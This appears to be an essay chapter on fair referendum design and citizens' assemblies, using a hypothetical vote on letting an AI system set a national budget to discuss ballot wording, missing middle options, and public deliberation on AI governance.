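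*If at First You Don't Succeed* (Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal, 1982) analysed the 1971 votes in 111 of these districts, allowing for differences in income, local taxes and the number of students per family. Where the reversion was just too low to keep schools open, officials proposed budgets about 14% higher than where it was just high enough. The estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error from roughly 4% to 25%.

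Voters also seemed to misjudge what refusing would mean. The state gave districts an average of $229 per student, more than the $211 or so that schools needed to stay open, and would have paid it even if voters rejected the budget. But spending followed the pattern Ladha and colleagues would expect if voters didn't know about the money. They estimate that this ignorance raised proposed budgets by about 30%, and that the false belief that schools would close raised them by a further 14% in many districts. They inferred these beliefs from budgets instead of asking voters, so this is weaker evidence than a survey would have been.

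Officials who lost could try again. In 69 districts the first proposal passed. The other 42 held a second vote, for which 16 proposed the same budget and three asked for slightly more. All 42 eventually passed a budget, though four needed four votes. The model's prediction that officials would ask for less each time was largely wrong. Ladha and colleagues suggest that as school closures approached, more parents may have turned out and some opponents may have changed their minds.

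A government that can keep repeating a referendum needs to win only once. If voters in the example country rejected the AI system three times and then approved it as the human budget office ran out of money, their Yes vote would be poor evidence of what they wanted.

The best evidence comes from a change in Oregon law. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" let districts spend at least as much as the previous year even if voters said No. In *The twilight of the setter*, Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal (2017) found that this sharply limited officials' ability to win approval for large budgets by threatening voters with the reversion. The example country could likewise guarantee the budget office and the emergency service their current funding after a No vote, and announce this before the campaign.

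### The missing middle option

A ballot can mislead even when nobody is afraid. Suppose the voters in the example referendum hold these views about full delegation, limited delegation and none:

| Share of voters | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | Full | Limited | None |
| 25% | Limited | Full | None |
| 40% | None | Limited | Full |

In the example, full delegation wins by 60% to 40% on a ballot that offers only full delegation or none. The ministers could truthfully announce that 60% of voters had chosen full delegation, although 65% would have preferred limited delegation, which wasn't on the ballot. Limited delegation would also have beaten no delegation by 60% to 40%, so the 60% result doesn't show which form of delegation voters prefer.

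Adding the third option doesn't guarantee that it will win. The result depends on how officials count the votes:

| Method | Winner |
|---|---|
| Each person votes for one option, and the most votes wins | None, with 40% |
| Officials eliminate the last-placed option and transfer its votes | Full, by 60% to 40% |
| Officials compare every pair of options | Limited, which beats both others |

Limited delegation does badly under the first two methods because few people rank it first, though nobody ranks it last. Comparing the options in pairs seems fairest here because a majority prefers the winner to each alternative.

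Sometimes no option beats all the others. For example, three equal groups of voters might rank the options differently. The first prefers full to limited to none, and the second prefers limited to none to full. The third prefers none to full to limited, perhaps because its members think that people and AI systems sharing control would be the most dangerous arrangement. Full then beats limited, limited beats none, and none beats full, each by two to one. This voting cycle lets whoever chooses the order of the votes choose the winner. None wins overall if the first vote is between full and limited, and full wins overall if the first vote is between limited and none.

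Cycles can't happen if everyone prefers whichever option is closest to their ideal on a scale from no delegation to full delegation. Voters may not think this way, but a government can find out by asking a sample of them to rank the options before it settles on a ballot.

### Votes with more than two options

Puerto Rico, an American territory, has voted seven times since 1967 on its relationship with the United States. According to *Puerto Rico's seven status plebiscites*, voters chose continued commonwealth status in 1967 and 1993, "none of the above" in 1998, and statehood in the four votes since.

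Puerto Rico's 1998 ballot offered statehood, independence, a looser association with the United States, the current commonwealth and "none of the above". The parties couldn't agree on what "commonwealth" meant, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Puerto Rico's Stalemate*. The governor's party, which wanted statehood, wrote the definition. CBS News reported that this definition suggested Congress could take away Puerto Ricans' American citizenship. The party that supported the commonwealth therefore asked people to vote for "none of the above", which won with 50.3%, ahead of statehood with 46.5%. Puerto Rico Report's *And yet more confusion over commonwealth Puerto Rico's plebiscite history* gives these figures and puts the vote for the commonwealth as defined on the ballot at 0.06%. Five years earlier, the commonwealth had won with 48.6%.

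The governor, Pedro Rosselló, still declared victory, arguing that nearly everyone who had chosen an actual status had chosen statehood. "None of the above" let voters reject a ballot they thought unfair, but it couldn't show what they wanted instead.

Puerto Rico Report adds that many of those voters probably wanted an enhanced form of commonwealth, which the government had left off the ballot as legally unworkable. José Serrano, a member of Congress, compared the idea to a letter to Santa Claus. It is reasonable to leave an option off a ballot because it is unworkable. If engineers can't build an AI system that reacts within seconds and also waits for a minister to approve each action, the ballot shouldn't offer one. But a neutral body should decide what is impossible, and an option's opponents shouldn't write its definition.

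Puerto Rico's 2012 referendum asked two questions. On the first, about 54% of voters rejected the island's current status. On the second, statehood won 61% of the votes for an alternative, but nearly 500,000 people left the question blank, so only about 44% of everyone who took part chose statehood. Supporters of statehood could cite the 61%, while opponents could cite the 44%.

New Zealand has done better by holding its votes in two stages. In September 1992 it asked voters whether they wanted to change the electoral system, and which of four alternatives they preferred. Almost 85% wanted a change, and about 70% of those who chose an alternative picked mixed-member proportional representation. In November 1993 that system beat the existing one by 54% to 46% in a binding vote. The 1992 majority for change had included people who wanted different replacements, and some who grew less keen once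 they had a specific one to consider. Turnout was also much higher in the second vote.

The country used two stages again when it considered a new flag. In 2015 voters ranked five designs, one of which Parliament had added after a public petition. In 2016 they chose the existing flag over the winning design by about 57% to 43%. Critics complained that the government should have asked whether people wanted a new flag before paying for a contest to design one.

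A two-stage vote would work well for the voters in the table of preferences above. Limited delegation would beat full delegation by 65% to 35%, then beat the current arrangement by 60% to 40%. But opponents of any delegation might vote for full delegation in the first stage, hoping it would be easier to defeat in the second. If they all did this, full delegation would reach the second stage with 75% of the vote and then win, which is the result they like least.

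Before its 2014 referendum on independence, Scotland considered a middle option of more powers for Scotland, but the ballot offered only Yes and No. The BBC's *Scottish independence reports* records that a committee of the British Parliament found the idea of an extra question attractive at first sight, but thought it had "several fatal defects". Days before the vote, the leaders of the three main British parties promised Scotland more powers if it voted No, which it did by 55% to 45%. The promise made the omitted option part of what a No vote meant, after some people had already voted by post.

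### Testing the question

Britain's independent Electoral Commission must by law assess whether voters will understand the question in any referendum bill before Parliament. Its main criteria, given in Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 29th October 2013* (2013), are that a question should be clear, simple, to the point and unambiguous. The Commission counts the introductory text and the possible answers as part of the question.

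The Scottish government first proposed asking, "Do you agree that Scotland should be an independent country?" In late 2012 the polling company Ipsos tested this question for the Electoral Commission by interviewing 203 people and holding discussions with another 62. Ipsos' *Referendum on Scottish Independence* reports that people understood the question easily and could give the answer they intended. But supporters and opponents of independence both thought "Do you agree" pushed people towards Yes. One voter quoted in Lord Ashcroft Polls' *Electoral Commission rejects SNP's biased referendum question* said you can say no, but "it goes against the grain". The final ballot asked, "Should Scotland be an independent country?"

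People in the Ipsos test expected the biased wording to affect only the very undecided or "easily led". A poll gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. UK Parliament's *Current separation referendum question "biased" says Scottish Affairs Committee* (2012) describes how 3,900 Scottish adults answered three versions:

| Version | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you agree" that Scotland should become independent? | 41% | 59% |
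| The same, with "or disagree" added | 39% | 61% |
| Should Scotland become independent or remain part of the United Kingdom? | 33% | 67% |

If the pollster split the sample evenly, the two-point gap between the first two versions could easily be chance. The eight-point gap is too big for that, but "Do you agree" may explain only a little of it, because the third version also reminded people what they would be leaving. Few members of the committee that publicised the poll wanted independence, but its chair's complaint that the Scottish government was trying to be both "player and referee" was fair, and it applies equally to the ministers in the example.

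The question about leaving the European Union went through several versions. A 2013 bill proposed asking voters whether they thought the country should be a member. The Electoral Commission objected that a few people didn't know whether it already was one, according to New Statesman's *EU referendum question should be changed avoid confusion says Electoral Commission* (2013). The next version asked whether the country should "remain a member". For the Electoral Commission (2015), the research agency GfK tested this version with five focus groups and 89 interviews. People understood it, but some found it unbalanced because it mentioned only remaining, and because Yes meant keeping things as they were. The Commission didn't think the wording was significantly leading, but it worried that the losing side would reject the result. It recommended the answers "Remain" and "Leave", which Parliament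 adopted for the 2016 vote.

Democratic Audit's *The EU Referendum Bill raises important questions for the future conduct* points out that this reasoning would count against almost any Yes/No question, including the Scottish one the Commission had recommended three years earlier. It suggests that the word "remain" may have caused the problem. Interviews and focus groups are good at showing that people misread or distrust a question, but they are too small to measure how many votes a change of wording would shift.

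### How many votes wording can move

Measuring the effect of wording requires a split-ballot experiment. Franklin & Marshall College Poll's *Ballot initiatives how wording matters* explains that researchers randomly give people different versions of a question, so any difference in the answers comes from the wording and not from who answered.

The Journalist's Resource's *State ballot questions and the power of wording* describes one of the largest wording effects, found in an experiment by Jeff Hastings and Damon Cann. They showed 828 people a proposal to ban same-sex marriage. About 39% voted for it when it was titled "Eliminate the Right of Same-Sex Couples to Marry", and just over 50% when it was titled "Protect Marriage". The title mostly affected whether people voted or abstained, and seldom made anyone switch sides. It had little effect on people with a college education.

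*Status Quo Bias in Ballot Wording*, by Barber, Gordon and colleagues, tested for status quo bias, a tendency to favour whatever already exists, in votes on five policies affecting minority rights. It found that the bias changed the vote by 5 to 8 percentage points, with the largest effect among the least informed.

Even plain language can influence a vote. In a study of 240 Ohio voters by Hillary Shulman and colleagues, summarised by The Journalist's Resource, people who knew little about a proposal were more likely to vote Yes if the question was easy to read, and more likely to vote No or skip it if it contained jargon. Plain wording is still better, because a confused voter's No isn't an informed refusal.

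People in these experiments usually see a question without a campaign, and a campaign seems to make wording matter less. The political scientist Craig Burnett co-wrote a 2015 study in which simple changes to the text of two proposals shifted many votes, even though people usually have firm views on those subjects. But the wording had much less effect when voters also learned which well-known groups supported or opposed each proposal. In a smaller follow-up, only 6% of people clicked on a link to read the full proposal, so a short list of endorsements may help voters more than a long document.

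In 2010 a court ordered changes to the wording of two California propositions, but Fresno County mistakenly kept the old wording, which made it possible to test the effect of wording in a real election. Binder, Childers and Johnson (2015), in *Campaigns and the Mitigation of Framing Effects on Voting Behavior*, compared the county's results with those of the rest of the state. The wording affected the vote on Proposition 22, about the division of tax revenue, which attracted little attention. They found no statistically significant effect on Proposition 23, a fiercely contested attempt to overturn the state's global-warming law. With one county and two propositions, the study can't rule out a small effect in big campaigns, but its results are consistent with Burnett's experiment.

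Burnett told The Daily Signal in *Ballot Language Wars Reshape Major Referendums Before a Single Vote Is Cast* that nobody can be certain whether wording changed a real result, because we can't run the same election twice. When the result is close, it is safer to suspect that wording changed it.

A referendum on handing the national budget to AI would get plenty of attention, and a long campaign would probably reduce the wording effect to less than 5 to 8 points. Even an effect that large would not change the winner if 60% voted Yes. The choice of options is a more serious problem. Most voters could prefer limited delegation to both alternatives, but it cannot win, however well informed they are, because it is not on the ballot.

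### The Venice Commission's code

The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, sets standards for fair votes in its *Revised Code of Good Practice on Referendums* (2022). Under the code, a question must be clear and must not mislead or suggest an answer. In particular, it must not mention the presumed consequences of approving or rejecting the proposal. Officials must also tell voters what legal effect the result will have. Canada's Supreme Court similarly required a clear question and a clear majority before Quebec could negotiate its secession.

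Voters in the example country need to know the legal effect of a No vote, such as "If most people vote No, Parliament will continue to decide the budget." Otherwise they have to guess the reversion point, as Oregon's voters did. A presumed consequence, such as "A No vote will let our rival overtake us," is a prediction and belongs in the campaign.

The Venice Commission also requires "unity of content", which means that the parts of one question must have a real connection, so that voters don't have to accept or reject unrelated proposals as a package. The example ballot breaks this rule by combining the budget with emergencies. Suppose 30% of voters strongly want the AI system to handle emergencies but slightly dislike having it handle the budget, while another 30% strongly want it to handle the budget but slightly dislike having it handle emergencies. The other 40% want neither. The package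 wins by 60% to 40%, but either half would lose by 70% to 30% if people voted on it separately.

The code's rule that people must be able to answer with Yes, No or a blank vote is harder to follow, because it seems to exclude a choice among three options. Switzerland comes close to satisfying it when a citizens' initiative and parliament's alternative are on the same ballot. People vote Yes or No to each and may approve both. In a further question, they choose which they would prefer if both pass.

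### A better ballot for the example country

Suppose the ministers' advisers had drafted this question:

> Do you agree that our country should protect its future by letting an advanced AI system set the national budget and direct the response to emergencies, such as floods and epidemics?

An independent body could replace it with two ballots, one for each power. The budget ballot might read:

> Parliament now decides the national budget, using proposals prepared by officials. If voters approve neither change below, this will continue.
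>
> 1. Should the AI system described in the voters' guide prepare the budget for the next three years, with Parliament able to amend or reject it? (Yes / No)
>
> 2. Should the AI system described in the voters' guide decide the budget for the next three years, without Parliament's approval? (Yes / No)
>
> 3. If both changes pass, which should take effect? You may answer this even if you voted No to both. (Change 1 / Change 2)

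The revised question omits "Do you agree" for the same reason that Scotland's did. "Protect its future" assumes a consequence and "advanced" is praise, so both belong in the campaign rather than in the question. The emergency powers have a separate ballot because a voter might reasonably trust an AI system to manage floods but not pensions.

The introduction describes the current arrangement because some people won't know it, just as some British voters didn't know their country was in the European Union. Pennsylvania shows what can happen without such a reminder. In April 2016, voters there narrowly rejected raising judges' retirement age to 75, on a ballot that mentioned the current age of 70. That vote didn't count. In November the ballot left out the current age, and the change passed with about 51%. Different people voted in April and November, so the wording may not be the whole explanation.

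The new wording replaces "set the budget" with "decide the budget, without Parliament's approval" because the original phrase could mean that the system only made suggestions. The reference to the voters' guide stops ministers from treating a Yes as permission to install a different system. People can see from the three-year limit how long their permission lasts, and from the sentence about a No vote what they can go back to.

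The first change adds the missing middle option, which must include the word "amend." An AI that only writes proposals can have a lot of power if nobody else is allowed to write one. If Parliament could only accept or reject the AI system's budget, the system would be in the same position as the Oregon school officials, and rejection might leave the country with no budget.

The third question matters most to people who oppose both changes. With the preferences in the earlier table, each change would pass by 60% to 40%. If only people who had voted Yes answered the third question, full delegation would win by 35 votes to 25. If opponents answered too, limited delegation would win by 65 to 35. Election officials would need to explain that people can vote No twice and still choose between the changes without contradicting themselves.

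This ballot is longer than the original, which leaves more room for misunderstanding, so the independent body should test it before using it. It should interview people to see whether they can explain what each answer would do. It should also run a split-ballot experiment with a few thousand people, which could compare "AI system" with "computer system" or reverse the order of the two changes. If a small edit moved support by ten points, that would suggest many people hadn't yet made up their minds, and the country would do better to wait.

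Even with better wording, somebody still has the power to define the middle option. Ministers who wanted full delegation could describe a limited version so clumsy that few people would choose it, much as Puerto Rico's statehood party did with the commonwealth. An independent commission or a citizens' assembly could draft the options instead. The rules could also let residents add a competing proposal by collecting enough signatures, as New Zealanders did with a flag. In the agenda-setter example, ministers who had frightened voters into accepting 80% would then face a competing proposal of 20%. The median voter would choose it if it promised the same protection from the rival state.

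## What citizens' assemblies can and cannot contribute

In a citizens' assembly, residents chosen by lot would draft the ballot. Over several weekends they would hear from the budget office, the company selling the AI system and its critics, then discuss the evidence and recommend which options to put to the country. They would have far more time for the question than most voters, and no ministerial career to protect. But the other residents wouldn't have chosen them and couldn't vote them out.

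### How an assembly works

In November 2025, 40 people from French-speaking Switzerland spent four days discussing AI at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes how they were chosen. The Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 randomly selected addresses, and each received a letter with a questionnaire. Of the 734 people who answered, 177 were interested and free on all four days. The organisers drew the 40 from these 177 in a lottery weighted so that the group would resemble the region in age, sex, education and politics.

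The lottery drew at random from volunteers, who were not themselves a random sample of the people invited. Only about one in 40 of those invited reached the draw. Of those who answered the questionnaire and gave their politics, 11.2% placed themselves clearly on the right, compared with 6.8% of the volunteers. The weighting raised their share to 8.1% of the assembly, or three people.

Weighting can correct only for what the organisers measure, and only among people who reply. EPFL thinks the technical subject may have discouraged people who felt they didn't know enough about AI. An assembly on handing decisions to AI would face the same problem, and the people who stayed away might be the ones who most distrusted the idea.

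A larger assembly is also more likely to reach the decision the whole country would reach. Suppose 60% of a country would support a proposal after hearing the evidence. A perfectly random assembly of 40 people would produce a majority for it about 87% of the time, and one of 99 about 98% of the time. Real assemblies are less reliable because attendance is voluntary, so their members are not a perfectly random sample.

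The Swiss members spent much of their first day learning about AI and talking in small groups about how they used it. They agreed on their own rules, including balanced speaking time and confidentiality. Later they chose the issues that mattered most to them and turned these into 20 proposals.

A related method, the Deliberative Poll, doesn't ask participants to agree on anything. The Deliberative Democracy Lab's *California Considers* describes how participants fill in a confidential survey when the organisers first contact them and another after a weekend of small-group discussions and sessions with experts. Participants who would rather not argue with their group can still record their opinions in private.

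Organisers can influence an assembly without rigging it, because they usually choose the question and the witnesses. The Swiss assembly was hosted by a university research centre, and its proposals included long-term funding for research. This doesn't show that anyone steered the members. In the survey beforehand, 57% of respondents already trusted universities and research institutes to handle AI responsibly, while 10% trusted technology companies. A host with nothing to gain from the answer would still have been a better choice.

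Recruiters can also simply cheat. In early 2018 it emerged that a recruiter for Ireland's citizens' assembly had found seven replacement members through personal contacts instead of the proper procedure. By then the assembly had finished its most important work, on abortion.

### Assemblies whose proposals went to a vote

Since 1983 Ireland's constitution had given a fetus the same right to life as the pregnant woman. The assembly of 99 residents, chaired by a judge, spent five weekends on the subject in 2016 and 2017. In the final votes, 64% of members supported allowing abortion for any reason, a more liberal position than most politicians had expected. A parliamentary committee studied the recommendations, and in May 2018 the country voted by 66.4% to 33.6% to remove the constitutional ban.

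Supporters of assemblies often cite this case, but polls had already found wide support for reform, so it doesn't show that the assembly changed many votes. The assembly's main contribution was probably to persuade nervous politicians that they could safely hold a referendum.

A later Irish assembly, on gender equality, recommended replacing the constitution's language about a woman's "life within the home" with an obligation on the state to take reasonable measures to support care at home and in the community. The government instead proposed that the state "shall strive" to support care within families. In March 2024, 73.9% of voters rejected this amendment and 67.7% rejected another that would have widened the definition of the family. Nobody knows whether the assembly's wording would have done better, because the government never put it to a vote.

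Two Canadian provinces asked citizens' assemblies whether to change their electoral systems. British Columbia's assembly had 160 members and a chair and worked for most of 2004, while Ontario's had 103 members and a chair. Both voted by huge majorities to recommend a more proportional system, but both proposals failed.

| Vote | Support in the assembly | Support in the referendum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
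| British Columbia, 2005 | 146 to 7 | 57.7% | Failed, because it needed 60% |
| British Columbia, 2009 | No new assembly | 39.1% | Failed |
| Ontario, 2007 | 94 to 8 | 36.9% | Failed |
| Ireland on abortion, 2018 | 64% for abortion without restriction as to reason | 66.4% for removing the ban | Passed |

Surveys by Fred Cutler and colleagues in British Columbia found that people who knew about the assembly were more likely to vote for its proposal, often because they saw the members as people like themselves. Many Ontarians knew little about their assembly on polling day.

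When British Columbia voted on the same system a second time, support fell by almost 19 points. The campaign was different, and the question now named the existing system as an alternative. Even when 95% of an assembly supports its own proposal, ministers can't infer from that how the public will vote on it.

### France's promise

In 2019 President Emmanuel Macron promised to send the proposals of a Citizens' Convention on Climate "without filter" to a referendum, to parliament or directly into regulations. Its 150 members met for seven weekends and produced 149 proposals for cutting France's emissions, in a spirit of social justice, by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030.

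Macron immediately set aside three of the assembly's proposals, including a tax on dividends. Ministers and parliament weakened others. In February 2021 the members met and gave the government an average of 3.3 out of 10 for how far it had taken up their proposals. A planned referendum on putting climate protection in the constitution never happened because the two houses of parliament couldn't agree on the text.

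Parliament had good grounds for changing some of the proposals, since voters had elected it and not the convention. The mistake was promising otherwise at the start. In the example country, the ministers could make a smaller promise and put it in law, for instance that the assembly's options will appear on the ballot unchanged.

An assembly also has little power to enforce a promise after its members go home. Members of the French citizens' assembly could only give the government a bad mark, whereas a trade union that feels cheated can still organise against the government two years later. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that research on AI and democracy concentrates too much on lotteries and deliberation, and should pay more attention to publics that last.

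### Oregon's one-page statements

Oregon uses a small assembly to inform voters, who still make the decision. In its Citizens' Initiative Review, which began in 2010, about 20 voters chosen by lot spend several days questioning both campaigns and outside experts about a ballot measure. They then write a one-page statement of the main facts and the best arguments on each side, and the state prints it in the official pamphlet it mails to voters.

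John Gastil, Katherine Knobloch and colleagues tested these statements in survey experiments. In 2012 they gave some Oregon voters the statement on a measure about corporate tax refunds. Those who read it did better than the control group on nine of ten factual questions.

The statements can also change votes. In 2010, 21 of the 24 members of one panel opposed a measure to impose longer minimum sentences for some crimes. In an experiment, roughly two-thirds of people who hadn't seen the panel's statement supported the measure, compared with about 40% of those who had. The measure still passed, with 57% of the vote.

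A likely reason is that many voters never read the statement. Only about half of Oregon's voters knew about the review in its early years. If a third of voters read a statement that shifted support among readers by 25 points, the overall result would shift by about eight points.

The knowledge scores matter more for consent than the change in votes does, because people who had merely copied the panel's conclusion would have had no reason to know more facts. In the example referendum, a page like this could explain how long it takes to switch the system off, in words that ordinary residents had found clear.

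### Lafont's objection

Suppose the ministers cancel the referendum and ask 99 residents to decide instead. After six weekends, 70 of them vote for the AI system. The philosopher Cristina Lafont argues in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) that a decision like this can't bind everybody else. Her argument runs roughly like this:

1. People govern themselves only if they can see the laws they obey as something they could endorse on reflection.
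2. Assembly members learn and change their minds. By the end, their opinions may differ a great deal from those of the public they came from.
3. Residents who weren't there haven't heard the same evidence, and can't tell whether they would have ended up with the 70 or with the 29.
4. If the decision binds them anyway, they have to defer to it blindly.

Supporters of assemblies usually say that a lottery makes the members resemble the public and that deliberation makes their opinions better informed. Lafont points out that these two virtues conflict, because the more the members learn, the less their opinions resemble everyone else's. The Canadian figures fit this well, although they can't show who was right about the voting system.

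James Fishkin, who developed the Deliberative Poll, argues that an assembly shows what the public would think if it had a proper chance to consider the issue. That is useful to know, but it is only hypothetical consent and can't replace a vote.

Another reply is that people already obey laws made by legislators whose debates they didn't follow. Lafont answers that voters keep some control over legislators, because they can vote them out and parties have to defend their record. Randomly chosen assembly members never face an election and don't have to explain themselves to anyone.

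Landemore, who has defended government by lottery, stresses that everyone has an equal chance to serve, but that chance is small. In a country with four million adults, an assembly of 99 new members every year for 50 years would include about one adult in 800. An equal chance is fair in the way a lottery for school places is fair, but people who aren't drawn still haven't taken part in the decision.

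The political scientists Michael MacKenzie and Mark Warren suggest a more modest role, in which busy voters can treat an assembly as a trusted source, much as they use a newspaper or a party's endorsement, and then make up their own minds. This avoids Lafont's objection because voters are free to ignore the advice. She does not object to assemblies that advise, or that give people reasons to challenge a government's actions.

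Her objection also counts against deferring to an AI system, in some ways more strongly. Residents who asked an assembly member why she voted Yes would get an answer from somebody who has to live under the same budget. An AI system doesn't pay the taxes it sets, and its reasoning might be too difficult for anyone to follow. Someone who rejects rule by 99 well-informed neighbours because it requires blind deference can't easily accept rule by an AI system just because it is better informed.

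An AI system can build up a track record on floods, whereas a citizens' assembly meets only once. But a track record doesn't help with the value judgements in a budget, where deference is hardest to defend.

If an assembly approved an AI budget on everyone's behalf, residents would have to trust people they didn't choose about a system they couldn't assess.

### What the public has discussed about AI so far

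Meta ran some of the largest exercises, called Community Forums. Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, published in August 2026, describes them. In 2022, nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries met in small online groups to discuss harassment in Meta's virtual reality spaces. Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab helped run that forum.

Two further forums, in 2023 and 2024, each brought together more than 1,000 people to discuss how open AI chatbots should be with users, how they should handle cultural differences, and whether companies should keep people's data. In the 2023 forum, with participants from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, majorities thought a chatbot could use past conversations to improve its answers, and could behave like a human, as long as users knew about it. These are sensible opinions about a product, but holding them is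 far from agreeing to let the product make public decisions.

Also in 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked roughly 1,000 Americans to help write principles for a chatbot. They used Polis, an online tool where people submit short statements and vote on one another's. This was closer to an open-ended survey than an assembly, because the participants didn't meet or hear witnesses. About half of the resulting principles overlapped in substance with Anthropic's own list, and the public's version put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people.

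Anthropic trained a test model on the public's principles. It performed about as well as a model trained on the company's own principles and showed less bias on a standard test of social stereotypes. Landemore takes this as evidence that public input can make a model both better and more legitimate. The results give some support to the claim that public input can improve a model, but lower bias isn't evidence that the public has consented.

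Anthropic later took one principle from the exercise, about disability rights, into the constitution it used to train its Claude 3 models. A small internal team wrote the new constitution that the company published in January 2026, with advice from outside experts and from the model. The company has also used an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries, over one week, about their hopes for AI, but the users never discussed the subject with each other or voted on anything.

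Some recent exercises have had no AI company behind them. An Irish platform for patient groups, scientists and industry organised a jury of 24 people, which met from September to December 2024 to consider AI in healthcare. The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025) reports that the jury made 25 recommendations and wanted strong regulation. Fundamentally, the jurors believed that AI in healthcare should always work alongside people. An Irish parliamentary committee has since called for a citizens' assembly on AI policy and ethics, according to Irish Legal News' *Call for citizens’ assembly on AI policy and ethics*.

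The Swiss assembly came closest to addressing the question in the example referendum. Its members said they did not support AI making decisions in their place, and asked for limits on how much AI systems can decide by themselves. They summed this up as "AI, good servant, bad master". They also wanted everybody to be free not to use AI.

This is some evidence, though not strong, that people who have spent four days on the subject are wary of handing decisions to AI. The EPFL AI Center drew the message from spontaneous remarks at the end of the event. Nobody had shown the members a particular system with a good record and asked whether it should run flood control.

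California's 2026 exercise was open to far more people. Any resident could answer its online questionnaire, which ran from 7 May to 2 July (Engaged California, *Impact of AI on work*, 2026). A smaller group reflecting the state's workforce was then to discuss the ideas in live forums (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time*, 2026).

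The results came out in October. *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) lists the three themes with the most support: making AI companies answer for the harm they cause, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for where and how AI can be used safely. The questionnaire was about jobs, so respondents seem to have used it to raise other concerns. Because they chose to take part, they aren't a random sample, and their support for these themes doesn't show that most Californians share it.

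Participants in these exercises were not asked to authorise handing decisions to AI, and the results did not bind the sponsors. The governor's announcement says the recommendations "will help guide policy decisions", which leaves officials free to reject most of them. *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, an essay series from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, includes a warning that online platforms can engage people without giving them real influence unless an institution has committed to act.

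A government would be wrong to cite any of these events as public consent to AI decision-making, because the participants weren't asked for that permission and had no authority to give it for anyone else.

### Landemore's three tiers

Landemore would prefer a worldwide series of in-person assemblies, but she fears there may not be time. Her August 2026 plan therefore starts with something quick and replaces it with something better if time allows.

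In the first tier, companies would use their chatbots to ask people around the world what they want AI to do, what it should never do and who should govern it. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI each have roughly a billion monthly users, more than any government or broadcaster can reach. AI models would combine the answers into a draft constitution for AI within months. The results could also be reported by region, so that averaging wouldn't hide a disagreement between, say, Europe and India about data.

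The second tier would be a real-time online deliberation, with AI systems as facilitators, in which people would check and correct the first draft. The third would be local and national assemblies, ideally combined with referendums, leading to a global assembly that could ratify, amend or replace the earlier text.

The finished constitution would have no court to enforce it. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments often violate, though they face some consequences when they do. She would add other penalties for staying out, such as exclusion from joint safety research and from favourable deals on chips.

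She acknowledges that the first tier has weaknesses. Chatbot users aren't a representative sample of humanity, and the models that summarise their answers aren't neutral. She cites an investigation by The Economist that compared 25 leading models with a survey of values in 88 countries. The models were often more extreme than the average respondent, and some were more secular or individualist than any society. Having several models debate the draft would leave a record of their disagreements, but a few companies would still control all the models.

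Her answer to the problem of representation is that most early democratic constitutions excluded women, and later generations corrected them without declaring them void. This is a reason to start with an imperfect document and make it easy to change, but it doesn't show that the excluded people had consented. Women were subject to those constitutions even where they had no vote for a century or more.

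The first tier also has a circular problem, like the one that arises when chatbots brief voters. If the public's answers included "never let AI systems set taxes", an AI system would decide how prominently that appeared in the draft. Independent researchers could reduce the risk by publishing a random sample of the raw answers and having people summarise them separately. The plan would be stronger if it required this.

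The first tier looks well worth trying as a quick way to find out what worries people, but it is a very weak source of authority. A company or government might treat the interim draft as settled because a few hundred million people had contributed to it. Only the third tier, with its referendums, would let people give or refuse permission.

### A global assembly

A month later, Landemore and Tang assigned the global assembly the more specific purpose of giving the rivals in the AI stag hunt some reason to trust each other. The assembly would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of AI companies and national governments, so its judgement might convince people in Washington and Beijing who wouldn't believe each other.

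The one partial trial so far was a Global Assembly in 2021, in which 100 people chosen by lottery discussed climate change online and presented a declaration at the COP26 summit in Glasgow. The governments there were free to ignore it. Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign whose supporters include the organisation behind global assemblies, now aims to make community assemblies and global deliberation part of international AI governance.

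An assembly that mirrored the world's population would be awkward for the countries leading AI development. Of every 100 members, about 17 would be Chinese and four American. An American government might doubt that the Chinese members could speak freely, and a Chinese government might object to whoever chose the experts. The members also couldn't inspect a data centre themselves. They would depend on technical evaluators and could only judge whether their findings were good enough to rely on.

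A citizens' assembly could still be useful by reporting publicly that it asked a company for evidence and the company refused. Two governments might accept a panel of outsiders in that role. But the proposal works only if both governments agree in advance to treat the assembly as credible, and that agreement requires some of the trust the assembly is supposed to create.

*World Citizen Assembly about AI announcement*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also warns that an early assembly on AI could do damage if people treated it as humanity's final word. The post gives the example of a world assembly on the climate in the early 1970s, whose members might have concluded that air pollution was urgent and climate change could wait. Later politicians could then have cited them as a reason not to act. According to the post, most assemblies outside a few countries probably wouldn't raise AI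 safety unless somebody put it on the agenda. Repeating assemblies regularly with new members would help with the first problem, and briefing materials would help with the second, though whoever writes them could influence what the assembly discusses.

### Who should sponsor an assembly

Landemore's plan depends on AI companies for its first tier, and she appeals to their chief executives by name. She advised OpenAI on a 2023 programme that paid ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to test ways of gathering public input. She says the programme never came close to what the company's reach could support.

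Claudia Chwalisz, who leads DemocracyNext, has broader doubts. In a speech summarised in DemocracyNext's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance*, she called the labs' experiments promising but limited. The companies choose the questions, leaving out some important ones, and don't have to follow the answers. Some exercises took place only online or filtered out people who knew little about AI. She asked whether deliberation commissioned by an organisation can ever be real oversight of it, or only a sophisticated way of looking legitimate.

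The same doubt applies to governments. In the example country, the ministers want a Yes vote. They could convene an assembly to discuss how the AI system should set the budget, without letting members discuss whether the system should set it at all. If the assembly spent six weekends on the details, the main decision would look already made.

A California bill shows one way to limit a sponsor's influence. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, AB 2103 would let outside organisations help pay for the state's deliberations but bar them from choosing topics or taking part. It would also require annual reports on what happened to the previous year's recommendations. These rules wouldn't stop the state from choosing convenient topics itself, so the example country should also let residents put a topic forward by petition.

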